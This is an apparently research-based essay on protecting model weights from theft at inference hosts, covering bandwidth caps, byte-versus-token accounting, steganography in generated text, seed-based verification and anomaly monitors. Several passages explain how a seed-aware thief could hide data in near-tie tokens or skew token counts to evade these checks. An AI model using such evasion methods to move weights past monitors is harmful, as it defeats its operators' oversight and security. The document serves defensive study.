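Tightening the cap further would soon hurt customers, and within the cap a stolen gigabyte looks the same as a legitimate one. Comparing outbound bytes with tokens can tell them apart, because the allowance rises and falls with the load. Under the simple cap, a thief who takes five days sends three times as much data as the tokens account for. The surplus is 20 percent under the flexible cap, which is harder to detect, but the operator has weeks to detect it.

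The essay divides the work in much the same way. A cap slows a theft that would otherwise finish before anyone could react, so that it takes days or weeks. Monitoring and response then have to extend that to about two years, by which time newer models would have made the stolen one much less valuable. Anthropic also combines a cap with monitoring, since its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

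Compression makes the comparison harder. In the LMSYS tests, role-play conversations compressed to 0.05 of their size and general chat to 0.11, so a change in what customers talk about could double the bytes per token without any theft. A fixed average would then produce false alarms or force the operator to set a tolerance wide enough to hide the 20 GB a day. The outer data center can avoid this problem because it has both the recovered text and the weak model. It can compress each answer again and compare the resulting size with the number of bytes that arrived.

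## The case for verifying the text itself

The comparison and the cap both measure how much data leaves a host, not what the answers contain. If a thief hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, the surplus R stays near zero, so matching totals are weak evidence that a careful thief isn't stealing weights. Supporters of inference verification argue that the operator has to check whether the model would have written the text the host sent.

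### How much ordinary text can hide

Steganography is the hiding of data in ordinary-looking content. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a picture in which someone has changed the least significant bits of the pixels. The picture looks the same, but a recipient who knows the rule can read the message. In text, the message is hidden in the choice between words that fit equally well. For example, "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1.

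Early methods of hiding data in text altered existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms, and could carry little data. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), this is one reason researchers have moved to generating new text with language models. A language model already picks each token partly at random, and a thief can use encrypted data in place of the random numbers. Encrypted data looks random, so the text has the same statistics as ordinary model output and contains no extra words.

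The limit on what such text can carry is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of that choice in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit of entropy. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A thief can replace the randomness in a choice with hidden data, but adding more than that makes the text look odd. Rinberg and colleagues derive this limit from Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a 1948 result about the shortest possible encoding of a message. Thieves could get very close to the limit. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports a method that uses around 100 percent of the available entropy on several language models.

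The same limit applies to lossless compression, so the compression tests in the previous section also give a rough estimate of hiding capacity. The best lossless method in those tests reduced chat conversations to about 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, the host in the earlier example, which sends 864 million tokens a day, could hide about 162 MB a day without sending any extra bytes. A thousand such hosts could leak a one-terabyte model in about six days. Capacity should be lower for models that are more certain of their next token. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) describes this as a growing obstacle to hiding data in the output of modern models.

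The six-day figure also assumes that the thief's partner receives every answer. Customers can normally read only the answers to their own prompts, so the partner would need many accounts. Brown and colleagues model the amount stolen per day as the output each account receives, multiplied by the number of accounts the thief controls and by the share of the output that can hold hidden data. If the thief's accounts receive 1 percent of all answers, the theft takes about 20 months instead of six days.

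Reading the answers for signs of hidden data does not help much. A thief who ignored meaning could choose any of about 150,000 tokens at each step and send 17 bits with each one, but the result would be gibberish. A perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is, would probably detect the gibberish, but it would pass data hidden in natural-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Nicholas Hopper and colleagues. It implies that if ordinary cryptography works at all, some way of hiding data will get past any practical filter that sees only the text.

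### Rerunning an answer with the same seed

However, the defender can find out which random choices the host should have made. Software that picks tokens at random uses a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce the sequence.

Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 60 percent, "large" 30 percent and "huge" 10 percent. One common method lays these probabilities end to end, so that "big" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "large" those from 0.6 to 0.9, and "huge" the rest. If the random number generator produces 0.72, the software picks "large". A verifier with the same model and seed also gets 0.72, so "large" is the only choice it accepts. If a thief needs to send "big" to encode the next bit of stolen data, the word will fail the check even though it reads naturally.

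Rinberg and colleagues build a system around this idea. The gateway records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and software. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model. It then compares the token this copy would produce at each position with the one the customer received. Large differences go to the security team.

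The verification server feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together, as if both were a prompt, and gets the probabilities at every position in one pass, without generating the answer again. This is the prefill phase described earlier, which typically processes tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as normal generation. An early mismatch also doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the server predicts each token from the text that the host sent.

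Checking only a random sample of answers reduces the work further. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one, whether the provider sends a million answers a day or a billion. But a single altered answer may look almost normal, so the verifier will usually need to catch more than one. A sample of 12,460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least 100 altered answers.

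### Harmless differences between machines

Verification is difficult because two uncompromised machines do not always generate the same token. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the machine is processing at once. In the example above, the boundary between "big" and "large" might be at 0.6000 on one machine and 0.6001 on another. A draw of 0.72 would give "large" on both, but a draw of 0.60005 would give "large" on the first and "big" on the second.

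In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They mainly wanted to let customers and providers check that a model is running as advertised. Their team overlaps with Rinberg's. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations of three open models, using two types of GPU and two software packages. With the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

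Their method therefore scores how far the chosen token was behind the one the verifier expected, so a near-tie counts for much less than a wide gap. With 300 tokens, this score almost perfectly distinguished the original model from a version with weights rounded to four bits. It was less reliable at detecting small changes when the honest baseline mixed GPU types. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, it failed to detect a slight increase in the randomness setting until the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

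Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues note that it is widely used. A verifier would have to reproduce the drafting too, or allow more alternatives at each position, which would let a thief hide more data in the output.

### The leak that remains

Rinberg and colleagues used the same kind of score to calculate how much data a thief could still send. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They counted the tokens that the verifier would have accepted at each position, rather than simulating a theft. A thief can send nothing at a position where the verifier accepts only one token, and at most one bit where it accepts two. The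 resulting bound holds however the thief encodes the data.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was below 0.5 percent of what freely chosen tokens could carry. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of more than 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends one terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The 200-fold figure compares verification with no checks at all, since only gibberish carries the full 17 bits per token. Verification leaves the thief half a percent of that, or a little under 0.1 bits. Natural-looking text might hide 1.5 bits per token, so verification would still slow a thief limited to such text by a factor of 15 to 20. Compressing the weights to 256 GB first, as in the earlier example, would cut the 200 days to about 50.

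The limit is also per token, so a busier provider leaks more. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply 0.1 bits per token to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. That comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. They call this a worst case. The cluster would produce about 35 trillion tokens a day, more than seven times the output estimated above for Google's API in October 2026. At Google's estimated volume, sending a terabyte would take about 17 days, again assuming that the thief collects every answer.

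The false-positive rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. Both figures are per token, and even the lower one would wrongly flag at least one token in about 5 percent of 500-token answers, which is too many for an operator to investigate individually.

Rinberg and colleagues also show that the leak would shrink if the thief's partner did not know the seed. About 2 percent of positions in their experiments had more than one acceptable token, usually two. If the provider generates the randomness so that the host cannot search for favorable answers, the bound falls to a little over 0.02 bits per token. They warn that this bound rests on a simplified model, and that a thief might find prompts that produce more near-ties between tokens than usual.

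### What has to be trusted

Besides the tamper-proof log, the absence of side channels and the one-in-one-out rule described earlier, these limits depend on several conditions. Some are demanding, because the attacker already controls the inference hosts:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The verification server does not itself become a way to steal the weights, although it needs a copy of them.
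- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which records the server will check.
- The attacker cannot choose or bias the random seeds.

The verification server is easier to protect than an inference host. It can run slowly on isolated machines, with simple code that rarely changes. It needs to send out little more than whether an answer passed, so its outbound traffic could be capped very tightly. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest running several such servers, each under a separate team.

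Thieves who can choose the sampling seed can look for one that makes the honest sampling procedure produce the words they need, and every token then passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about whether users can set seeds. Their threat model lets outside customers do so, but in an appendix they rule this out and warn that it would sharply weaken the guarantees. The appendix is the safer guide, and they also recommend that providers not let users set seeds.

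### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues study how to make that decision. Counting answers with a mismatch would be almost useless, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers in their tests had at least one. They look instead at how close the choice between tokens was. When two tokens were nearly tied, honest machines produced different tokens 10 to 40 percent of the time, but when one was far ahead, this happened less than 0.1 percent of the time.

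Their monitor first uses honest answers as calibration data to estimate how often mismatches occur at each of seven minimum gaps. It then keeps a running score for new traffic. The score rises when wide-gap mismatches are more common than expected, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the traffic stays similar to the calibration data, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

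Text verification was tested on four models against two simulated attackers. The seed-blind attacker sees the model's probabilities but not the seed, so it sometimes substitutes a token where the expected one was clearly ahead. The seed-aware attacker can work out the expected token and substitutes another only in near-ties, where honest machines also produce different tokens. It therefore sends less data but is much harder to detect.

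| Model | Seed-blind attacker: median answers before alarm | Seed-aware attacker: highest rate tested, bits per token | Seed-aware attacker: streams caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught the seed-blind attacker every time, with no false alarms. Its results against the seed-aware attacker were mixed. At rates of 0.007 to 0.010 bits per token, it caught almost nothing on any model within 250 answers. The attacker could hide even at higher rates on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the outputs of honest copies of those two models differ more often. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, and a tiny rounding difference may change which parameters a token passes through. Ortega-Fernandez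 and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from other differences between the models.

A thief who controls a host would normally have the seed, so the seed-aware attacker is more realistic. To make the thief seed-blind, the provider would have to move the random choice to a separate machine that the thief does not control. Both simulated attackers also need the API to return the probabilities of alternative tokens, which some providers no longer offer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a thief could still steal the weights without these probabilities, but more slowly.

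The misses may be partly due to small samples. The monitor estimated its normal rates from only 125 honest answers per model, so its limits needed a wide margin for error. A provider with millions of known-good answers could set tighter limits. However, the thousand test streams for each setting all came from reshuffling the same 250 answers, so the perfect scores might not hold on more varied traffic.

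An undetected leak of 0.03 bits per token is slow. One terabyte of daily text, or about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each, would carry about 1.9 GB of hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 17 months, or four and a half months if the thief compressed it to 256 GB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets are still at risk. The host in the earlier example could hide about 3.3 MB a day at this rate, so a thief could steal a 10 MB adapter in about three days.

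Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the classification rule that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed. Under that rule, a token is "dangerous" only if it is both unlikely given the seed and ranked low by the model. An unlikely token that ranks high is "suspicious". They set the alarm to go off at the first dangerous token. The alarm missed the seed-blind attacker every time, because that attacker only chose tokens the model ranked highly. It also went off on every honest stream in the same test, because honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token for which the two machines' results differ.

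This criticism applies only to raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, which Rinberg and colleagues never proposed. False alarms were almost certain under that approach. The 250 honest answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would mean about seven false alarms. The missed attacks are a more serious problem. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-blind attacker sent an estimated 0.12 bits per token, although the bound is supposed to limit this to 0.1 bits or less. The bound assumes that suspicious tokens stay rare, so for it to hold in practice, the operator has to count them as well as dangerous tokens.

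### Removing the noise altogether

If two uncompromised machines always produced the same output, a thief could not use near-ties to hide stolen data. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. In tests on several families of open models, repeated runs gave bit-identical results when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software, and the number of requests processed together. Results also matched between two different chips of the same type.

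Four of these rarely change while a model is in service. The number of simultaneous requests changes constantly, but the host can record it as one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. These routines made Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking unpredictable, and a provider would have to replace them.

A verifier does not need the same chips as the inference server. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and tested it on Qwen3-4B. In one check of the model's attention calculations, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It does not yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

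Slow verification is affordable because the sample can be small. If a provider misreports 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record. Cankaya estimates that this many checks would take about three server processors running continuously for typical requests. Ten times as many checks on very long requests would take up to 275. Imitating the GPUs' rounding would probably multiply the number of processors by at least ten. Even so, thousands of processors would be a modest expense for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

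Cankaya's main interest is checking compliance with international agreements on AI, and the experiments did not simulate a weight theft. If the method works across a large commercial fleet, it would greatly strengthen the case for verification, because a single mismatch would be evidence of a fault or tampering and a seed-aware thief would have no honest errors to imitate. The provider would still need the log, the protected seeds and the trusted server.

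A cryptographic proof that the host ran the model correctly could also remove doubt, and a verifier can check it without having the weights. Such proofs are still far too slow for this purpose. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one recorded run of Llama-2-70B took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds. A provider that already has the weights can check the answer by rerunning the model, which takes far less computation.

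### Traffic that never reaches the log

Verification covers only the answers in the log. If a host sends a file by a route that the log misses, the verifier can rerun every recorded answer and find nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a false log would work just as well for the thief. The host could send one text and record the model's real answer in its place. The operator therefore needs separate evidence that the log is complete.

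Comparing bytes with tokens can provide much of that evidence. In the earlier example, the 50 GB surplus would be traffic that doesn't correspond to any recorded answer. A trusted log also improves the comparison, because the operator can measure the recorded text directly instead of estimating its size from an average.

A byte count would not reveal a false record of the same length as the real answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose a stricter check. Devices on every cable leaving the data center would compute a hash of everything that passes, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and rerun the computation that produced that data. The devices would also rewrite packet headers and regulate the timing of messages, because a thief can hide data in both without changing the text or the byte count. Cankaya and colleagues have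 not yet built and tested the full system.

Even with all of that in place, Cankaya and colleagues expect data hidden in the text to be by far the largest remaining leak. They compare the 40 megabits a second it could carry with the leak from a host in the same cluster that deliberately cuts answers off at chosen points and blames hardware failures, which could carry about a thousand bits a day.

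A thief with an unmonitored route out would have no reason to hide weights in generated text, which is far slower. A provider that cannot yet account for the bytes leaving its hosts should fix that first, because until then verifying the text guards only the slower route.

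## How closely token counts predict bytes

An operator can account for the bytes leaving a host only if the token count predicts them well, and the three views differ first over how well it does. The alarm works only if the prediction error is smaller than the amount a patient thief would send. A fixed limit works regardless of the error. Verification requires showing that no traffic bypassed the log, which a loose prediction can't do.

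Multiplying the token count by the average number of bytes per token gives a rough prediction, which can be wrong by a quarter or more when the mix of languages or the software changes. An operator who measures the text itself and knows the exact message format can predict nearly every byte.

### From 4 bytes of text to 220 bytes of traffic

OpenAI's *Streaming responses* explains that the company's API by default generates an entire answer before returning it in one piece. Chat programs usually request streaming instead, so the answer arrives as server-sent events, a series of small messages sent over a web connection that stays open.

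In the examples in Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, each piece of text travels in a two-line event. The first line names the type of event, and the second contains the text in JSON, a format that labels every value. In its most compact form, the event takes up 115 bytes plus the text. One example splits the 52-byte sentence "Okay, let's check the weather for San Francisco, CA:" into 13 events, an average of four bytes of text each. At 115 bytes per event, the formatting adds 1,495 bytes, almost 29 times the size of the sentence.

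Network software then adds a header at each layer. The table shows the size of a four-byte token as it passes through a common set of protocols, based on the header sizes in their standards.

| Layer | What it does | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Carries the text | 4 |
| JSON fields | Label the text | 80 |
| Server-sent event | Marks the event's type, start and end | 35 |
| HTTP/2 frame | Shows which answer the data belongs to | 9 |
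| TLS 1.3 record | Encrypts the data and reveals tampering | 22 |
| TCP header | Keeps data in order and tracks its arrival | 32 |
| IPv4 header | Gives the addresses of the two machines | 20 |
| Ethernet frame | Carries the packet over the local link | 18 |
| Total | | 220 |

The TCP figure includes a 12-byte timestamp that most systems add. The total would be 240 bytes with IPv6, the newer form of internet addressing, or 190 without timestamps if the byte counter also excluded the Ethernet frame. For the examples below, 200 bytes is close enough, with 4 bytes of text and 196 of overhead.

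Encryption does not make the total less predictable, because under modern TLS an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, *Whisper Leak*, 2025).

Small formatting choices matter more. Anthropic's documentation shows some events with a space after each colon and comma, and others without. The spaces add eight bytes per event. If the host in the earlier example sends its 864 million tokens a day at one token per event, the spaces add 6.9 GB a day, twice the size of the text.

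The number of packets can also vary for the same text. TCP treats a connection as a continuous stream, so if several events are waiting, it can send them in the same packet. An ordinary packet has room for nine of the one-token events in the table. At nine events per packet, each token takes about 158 bytes instead of 220, and the host's daily traffic falls from 190 GB to 136 GB. That 54 GB difference is larger than the 50 GB theft in the earlier example. The operator can correct for it easily, because network equipment normally counts packets as well as bytes.

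Some outbound bytes depend on the prompts instead of the answers. A machine that receives data over TCP sends back short acknowledgements, often one for every two packets. A prompt of 20,000 tokens, or about 80 KB, arrives in about 55 packets, so the host returns about 28 acknowledgements of 70 bytes each. That is nearly 2 KB, when the answer might be only 4 KB. If prompts get longer, the host will therefore send more bytes per generated token, and the operator needs to include the acknowledgements in the packet count.

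These examples use the formats that customers see, because providers rarely document the link between the inference host and the gateway. That link may well use a more compact format. The operator can choose the format, and the choice strongly affects how well the comparison works.

### How many tokens share a message

In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or recorded encrypted answers from 28 models and estimated how many tokens each event contained. Most services sent one token per event. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models averaged 4.4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 6.0, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. The services may have changed since. Batching can also vary within a service. Anthropic's documentation has one example that sends a comma by itself and another that sends a nine-word phrase in one event.

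The next table applies these batch sizes to the host from the earlier example, with a 196-byte envelope around each message. The last row excludes envelopes and shows the result if the host sent only each token's number in the model's vocabulary instead of text.

| Tokens per message | Bytes per token | Traffic per day | Share that is text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 173 GB | 2% |
| 4.4 | 49 | 42 GB | 8% |
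| 6 | 37 | 32 GB | 11% |
| 10 | 24 | 20.4 GB | 17% |
| 17.7 | 15 | 13 GB | 27% |
| 55 | 7.6 | 6.5 GB | 53% |
| Token numbers only, 3 bytes each | 3 | 2.6 GB | none |

The host does the same work in every row, but the traffic differs by a factor of 67 depending on the format. A 1 percent error in the expected total could therefore hide 1.7 GB of stolen data a day in the first row and 26 MB in the last.

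Changes in the envelope's size make bytes harder to predict from token counts, though a large envelope of constant size would do no harm. OpenAI numbers the events in some of its streams, so the envelope grows by a byte after the ninth event and by another after the ninety-ninth. Model names get longer, and a software update may add a field. OpenAI's *Streaming events* reference for its Chat Completions interface lists an ID, a creation time and a model name that every chunk of an answer repeats. With the other basic fields, these probably come to about 200 bytes before network headers, so an extra ten-character label would add about 5 percent.

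Some formats also send the same text more than once. OpenAI's *Streaming events* page for its second interface, Responses, describes four closing events that each contain the full text. They mark the end of the text, the content part, the output item and the whole response. A customer can therefore receive the same answer five times, once in pieces and four times whole. If a host used this format on its link to the gateway, the right value of b in the surplus formula would be about 20 bytes per token instead of 4.

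Cumulative messages are harder to predict. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found that some services sent each new token along with everything that came before it. For an answer of n tokens at four bytes each, the text then adds up to

4 × n(n + 1)/2 bytes

A 400-token answer contains 1.6 KB of text but takes 321 KB to send this way, or about 800 bytes per token. A 100-token answer takes about 200 bytes per token. If two hosts send the same number of tokens, one in 400-token answers and the other in 100-token answers, the first produces about four times the traffic, so no single value of b fits both. A provider that wants to compare bytes with tokens should avoid this format on the link it monitors.

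### How language and tokenizer change the average

The number of bytes per token also varies with the text. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives common strings a single token and breaks rare ones into pieces. Each family of models has its own tokenizer. Languages also differ in bytes per character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and a Thai, Hindi or Chinese character usually three.

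*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects together by running 540 MB of public text in 33 languages, along with code and mathematics, through the tokenizers of three open models. These are some of the results, in bytes per token.

| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.62 |
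| Chinese web pages | 4.37 | 4.51 | 4.22 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.43 | 4.61 | 4.36 |
| Program code | 3.47 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Mathematics | 3.28 | 3.63 | 3.57 |
| Russian | 6.67 | 5.41 | 5.85 |
| Arabic | 5.85 | 5.87 | 2.00 |
| Hindi | 6.10 | 4.32 | 3.28 |
| Vietnamese | 4.87 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| Thai | 10.28 | 2.87 | 6.66 |
| Amharic | 1.90 | 1.13 | 1.12 |

The rule of four bytes per token is reasonable for English, Chinese and ordinary chat, but it fails badly elsewhere. Across the study, the average ranged from 1.02 bytes per token for Sinhala with MiniCPM5-2B to 10.28 for Thai with Qwen3.8. The low figures occur where a tokenizer has few or no tokens for a script and encodes its characters byte by byte.

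Other measurements also show that bytes are easier to predict from token counts for English, because tokenizers differ less on it than on Hindi or Yoruba. Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers in *Tokka-Bench* and found that the best one for English was less than 1.1 times as efficient as GPT-2's from 2019. For Hindi, Gemma 3's tokenizer averaged 9.3 bytes per token and GPT-2's averaged 1.7. Recent tokenizers were almost identical on program code, probably because code uses few distinct characters and the developers train on much of the same code. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 1.22 to 1.26 tokens per English word across eleven tokenizers, but 1.7 to 3.1 per Yoruba word.

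Many published comparisons count characters, so an operator would need to convert their figures to bytes. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) gives 4.7 characters per token for English and 0.7 to 1.1 for four Indic languages, using the Qwen2.5 tokenizer. That is at least a fourfold difference in characters, but the difference in bytes is smaller because each character in those scripts takes three bytes. The Indic languages average about 2 to 3.3 bytes per token, compared with 4.7 for English.

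Even within English, the number of characters per token depends on the kind of text. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) tested ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. Essays had about 25 percent more characters per token than technical papers, and most tokenizers showed a nearly tenfold difference between emojis and essays or code. For a given kind of text, the tokenizers with the most and fewest characters per token usually differed by 20 to 50 percent, but the gap reached 100 percent for emojis and numbers.

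Suppose the host in the earlier example runs Qwen3.8 and the operator has set b to 4.43 from English traffic. If half the tokens become Russian, the true average rises to 5.55 and the host sends almost 1 GB a day more than expected, which could trigger a false alarm. If all the traffic becomes code, the host sends about 0.8 GB a day less than expected, and a thief could send that much stolen data without raising the surplus above zero.

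An attacker's accomplice could create such a gap deliberately by requesting long tables of numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that Qwen's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, so such a table takes little more than one byte per token. If the operator relies on the average number of bytes per token, each requested digit would let the host send more than three extra bytes unnoticed.

A model upgrade can abruptly change the average number of bytes per token. Anthropic warned in its *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement that the model's new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared over a million OpenRouter requests from before and after users switched models. Token counts for prompts rose by 32 to 45 percent relative to OpenRouter's own character-based count. Summerville observed the same inflation in answers,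 but those figures are less certain because the two models may also write differently. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 uses the same tokenizer, and its token counts are typically about 30 percent higher than those of the older models.

If the same text takes 30 percent more tokens, the average falls from four bytes per token to about 3.1. An operator who kept the old value of b would overestimate the example host's outbound data by 0.8 GB a day. R would fall instead of rising, so no alarm would sound. The monitor would become less sensitive, and the operator might not notice unless someone was also watching for negative surpluses.

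### Measuring the text instead of estimating it

The gateway receives the actual answers, so it does not need an average. It can count the bytes of each answer's text and use the sum in place of bT. If it also counts packets, the formula from the earlier section becomes

R = B − (L + eM + hP + K)

L is the measured size of the text and P is the number of packets. The envelope now has two parts, the wrapper around each message (e bytes) and the headers on each packet (h bytes). In the first table above, e is 146 and h is 70. Russian, Thai and code no longer need separate treatment, and a new tokenizer doesn't affect L.

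The gateway has to count the text as the host sent it. JSON uses quotation marks to show where a text begins and ends, so the host must put a backslash before any quotation mark inside the text. It must also write each line break as two characters. Program code has many quotation marks and line breaks. Some software also writes every non-ASCII character as a six-character code, which nearly triples the size of Russian text. The safest method is for the gateway to rebuild each message from the text, using the host's rules, and compare the result with the message that arrived.

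Token counts are still useful when the gateway measures the text directly. If a thief disguises 50 GB of weights as long answers made of random letters and digits, the gateway counts them as text, so L rises along with B and R stays near zero. But if the gateway runs the answers through the tokenizer, it will count many times the host's normal daily output. Random characters raise the count further because they take more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. The operator can use the byte count to check that nothing left the host except the recorded text, while the token count helps show whether the model could have generated that much text.

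### One text, several token counts

The gateway's recount will not always match the count that an honest host reports, because different token sequences can decode to the same text. A tokenizer encodes text by merging characters according to fixed rules, so it always produces the same sequence for a given text, known as the canonical one. It decodes by joining the strings that the tokens stand for. *FragToken* (2026) explains that if the rules merge tokens u and v into w, then both w and the pair u, v decode to the same text. A model picks tokens one at a time without having to follow the merging rules, so it may produce the pair instead of w.

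According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the number of token sequences that can encode a text grows exponentially with the text's length. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) contains a proof that, for the common types of tokenizer, an answer can't return to the canonical sequence once it has left it. This would explain the earlier finding that longer outputs are more likely to be noncanonical. Because the same text can be encoded in different ways, two customers can receive identical text and pay for different numbers of tokens.

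A small tolerance should cover the mismatch in honest traffic, but a compromised host could make the mismatch much larger. The vocabularies that Zhang and colleagues studied all contain a token for every byte, so a host could report a 4,000-byte answer as 4,000 tokens instead of 1,000, and those tokens would still decode to the correct text. An operator who assumed four bytes per token would then expect 16,000 bytes, which would let the host send 12,000 bytes of stolen data unnoticed. The operator can prevent this by measuring the text itself or by recounting the tokens at the gateway.

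Another solution is for the host to send only token numbers and let the gateway turn them into text. Three bytes are enough for each number, since they can distinguish more than 16 million values and the largest vocabulary in Gubler's comparison has 262,145 entries. Every token then takes exactly three bytes, whatever the language, and the gateway can count the tokens without guessing how the model split the text.

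The 2.6 GB in the earlier table leaves out envelopes, and a host that sent each number in its own message would lose most of the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to put about ten tokens from each of 128 answers into one message would fix that. Each message would hold 1,280 tokens, or 3,840 bytes, and need three packets. The first packet's envelope would take 196 bytes and the other two would take 70 each, adding about 0.2 GB a day. Labels to show which tokens belong to which answer would add a little more. The host's total would be under 3 GB a day, almost all of it exactly predictable. Collecting enough tokens to fill a message would add a delay of about an eighth of a second at 10,000 tokens a second.

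### When the host compresses its answers

Web servers often compress data before sending it. The most common program, gzip, replaces strings that have already appeared in the last 32 KB with short references, then gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Brotli, a newer alternative, works in a similar way but starts with a built-in dictionary of strings common on the web.

Compression makes the number of bytes sent depend on a text's content as well as its length. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the eavesdropping research, leaves compression out when it states how encrypted size relates to the size of the original text. Rinberg and colleagues give a typical gzip ratio of about 0.33 for text, but a sentence repeated a thousand times shrinks to almost nothing, and a string of random characters barely shrinks.

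Wrappers shrink even more than text. In a stream of one-token events, nearly everything except the token repeats, so a compressor that keeps its history between events can replace most of the 115-byte wrapper with a short reference. It can't shrink the TLS, TCP, IP and Ethernet headers, which other software adds after compression. The proportions in the first table would therefore be very different.

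Measuring the text before compression and the traffic after it would be a serious mistake. The example host's 3.46 GB of daily text would shrink to about 1.1 GB at a ratio of 0.33. If the operator still expected 3.46 GB, a thief could send out 2.3 GB a day unnoticed. Compressed or encrypted weights look nearly random, so they would barely shrink further, but the thief could still use the full 2.3 GB. An accomplice could widen the gap by asking for repetitive answers, which compress more.

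The easiest remedy is to turn off compression between the host and the gateway, and have the gateway compress answers for customers after the count. On an ordinary link inside a data center, the extra gigabytes hardly matter. Under a tight outbound cap they might, and a provider may then prefer gzip or the model-based compression described earlier.

In that case, a trusted machine should decompress each answer, compress it again and compare the two versions. It must use the same program, version and settings as the host. For a streamed answer, it must also force the compressor to output what it has so far at the same points as the host did, since each of those points adds a few bytes. The check should compare the actual bytes, not just the length, because a thief could hide data in gzip's optional file name and comment fields, or in the choice between valid encodings of the same text. That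 data would disappear when the gateway decompressed the answer.

### Padding against eavesdroppers

Some providers make message sizes hard to predict in order to protect customers' privacy, because anyone who can watch an encrypted connection can still see how large each message is.

If a service sends each token in its own message, the message sizes reveal the length of every token. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can be trained to turn sequences of these lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29 percent of an assistant's responses and could infer the topic of 55 percent. Most of the services they examined were vulnerable, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the vendors they studied neither padded nor compressed their traffic.

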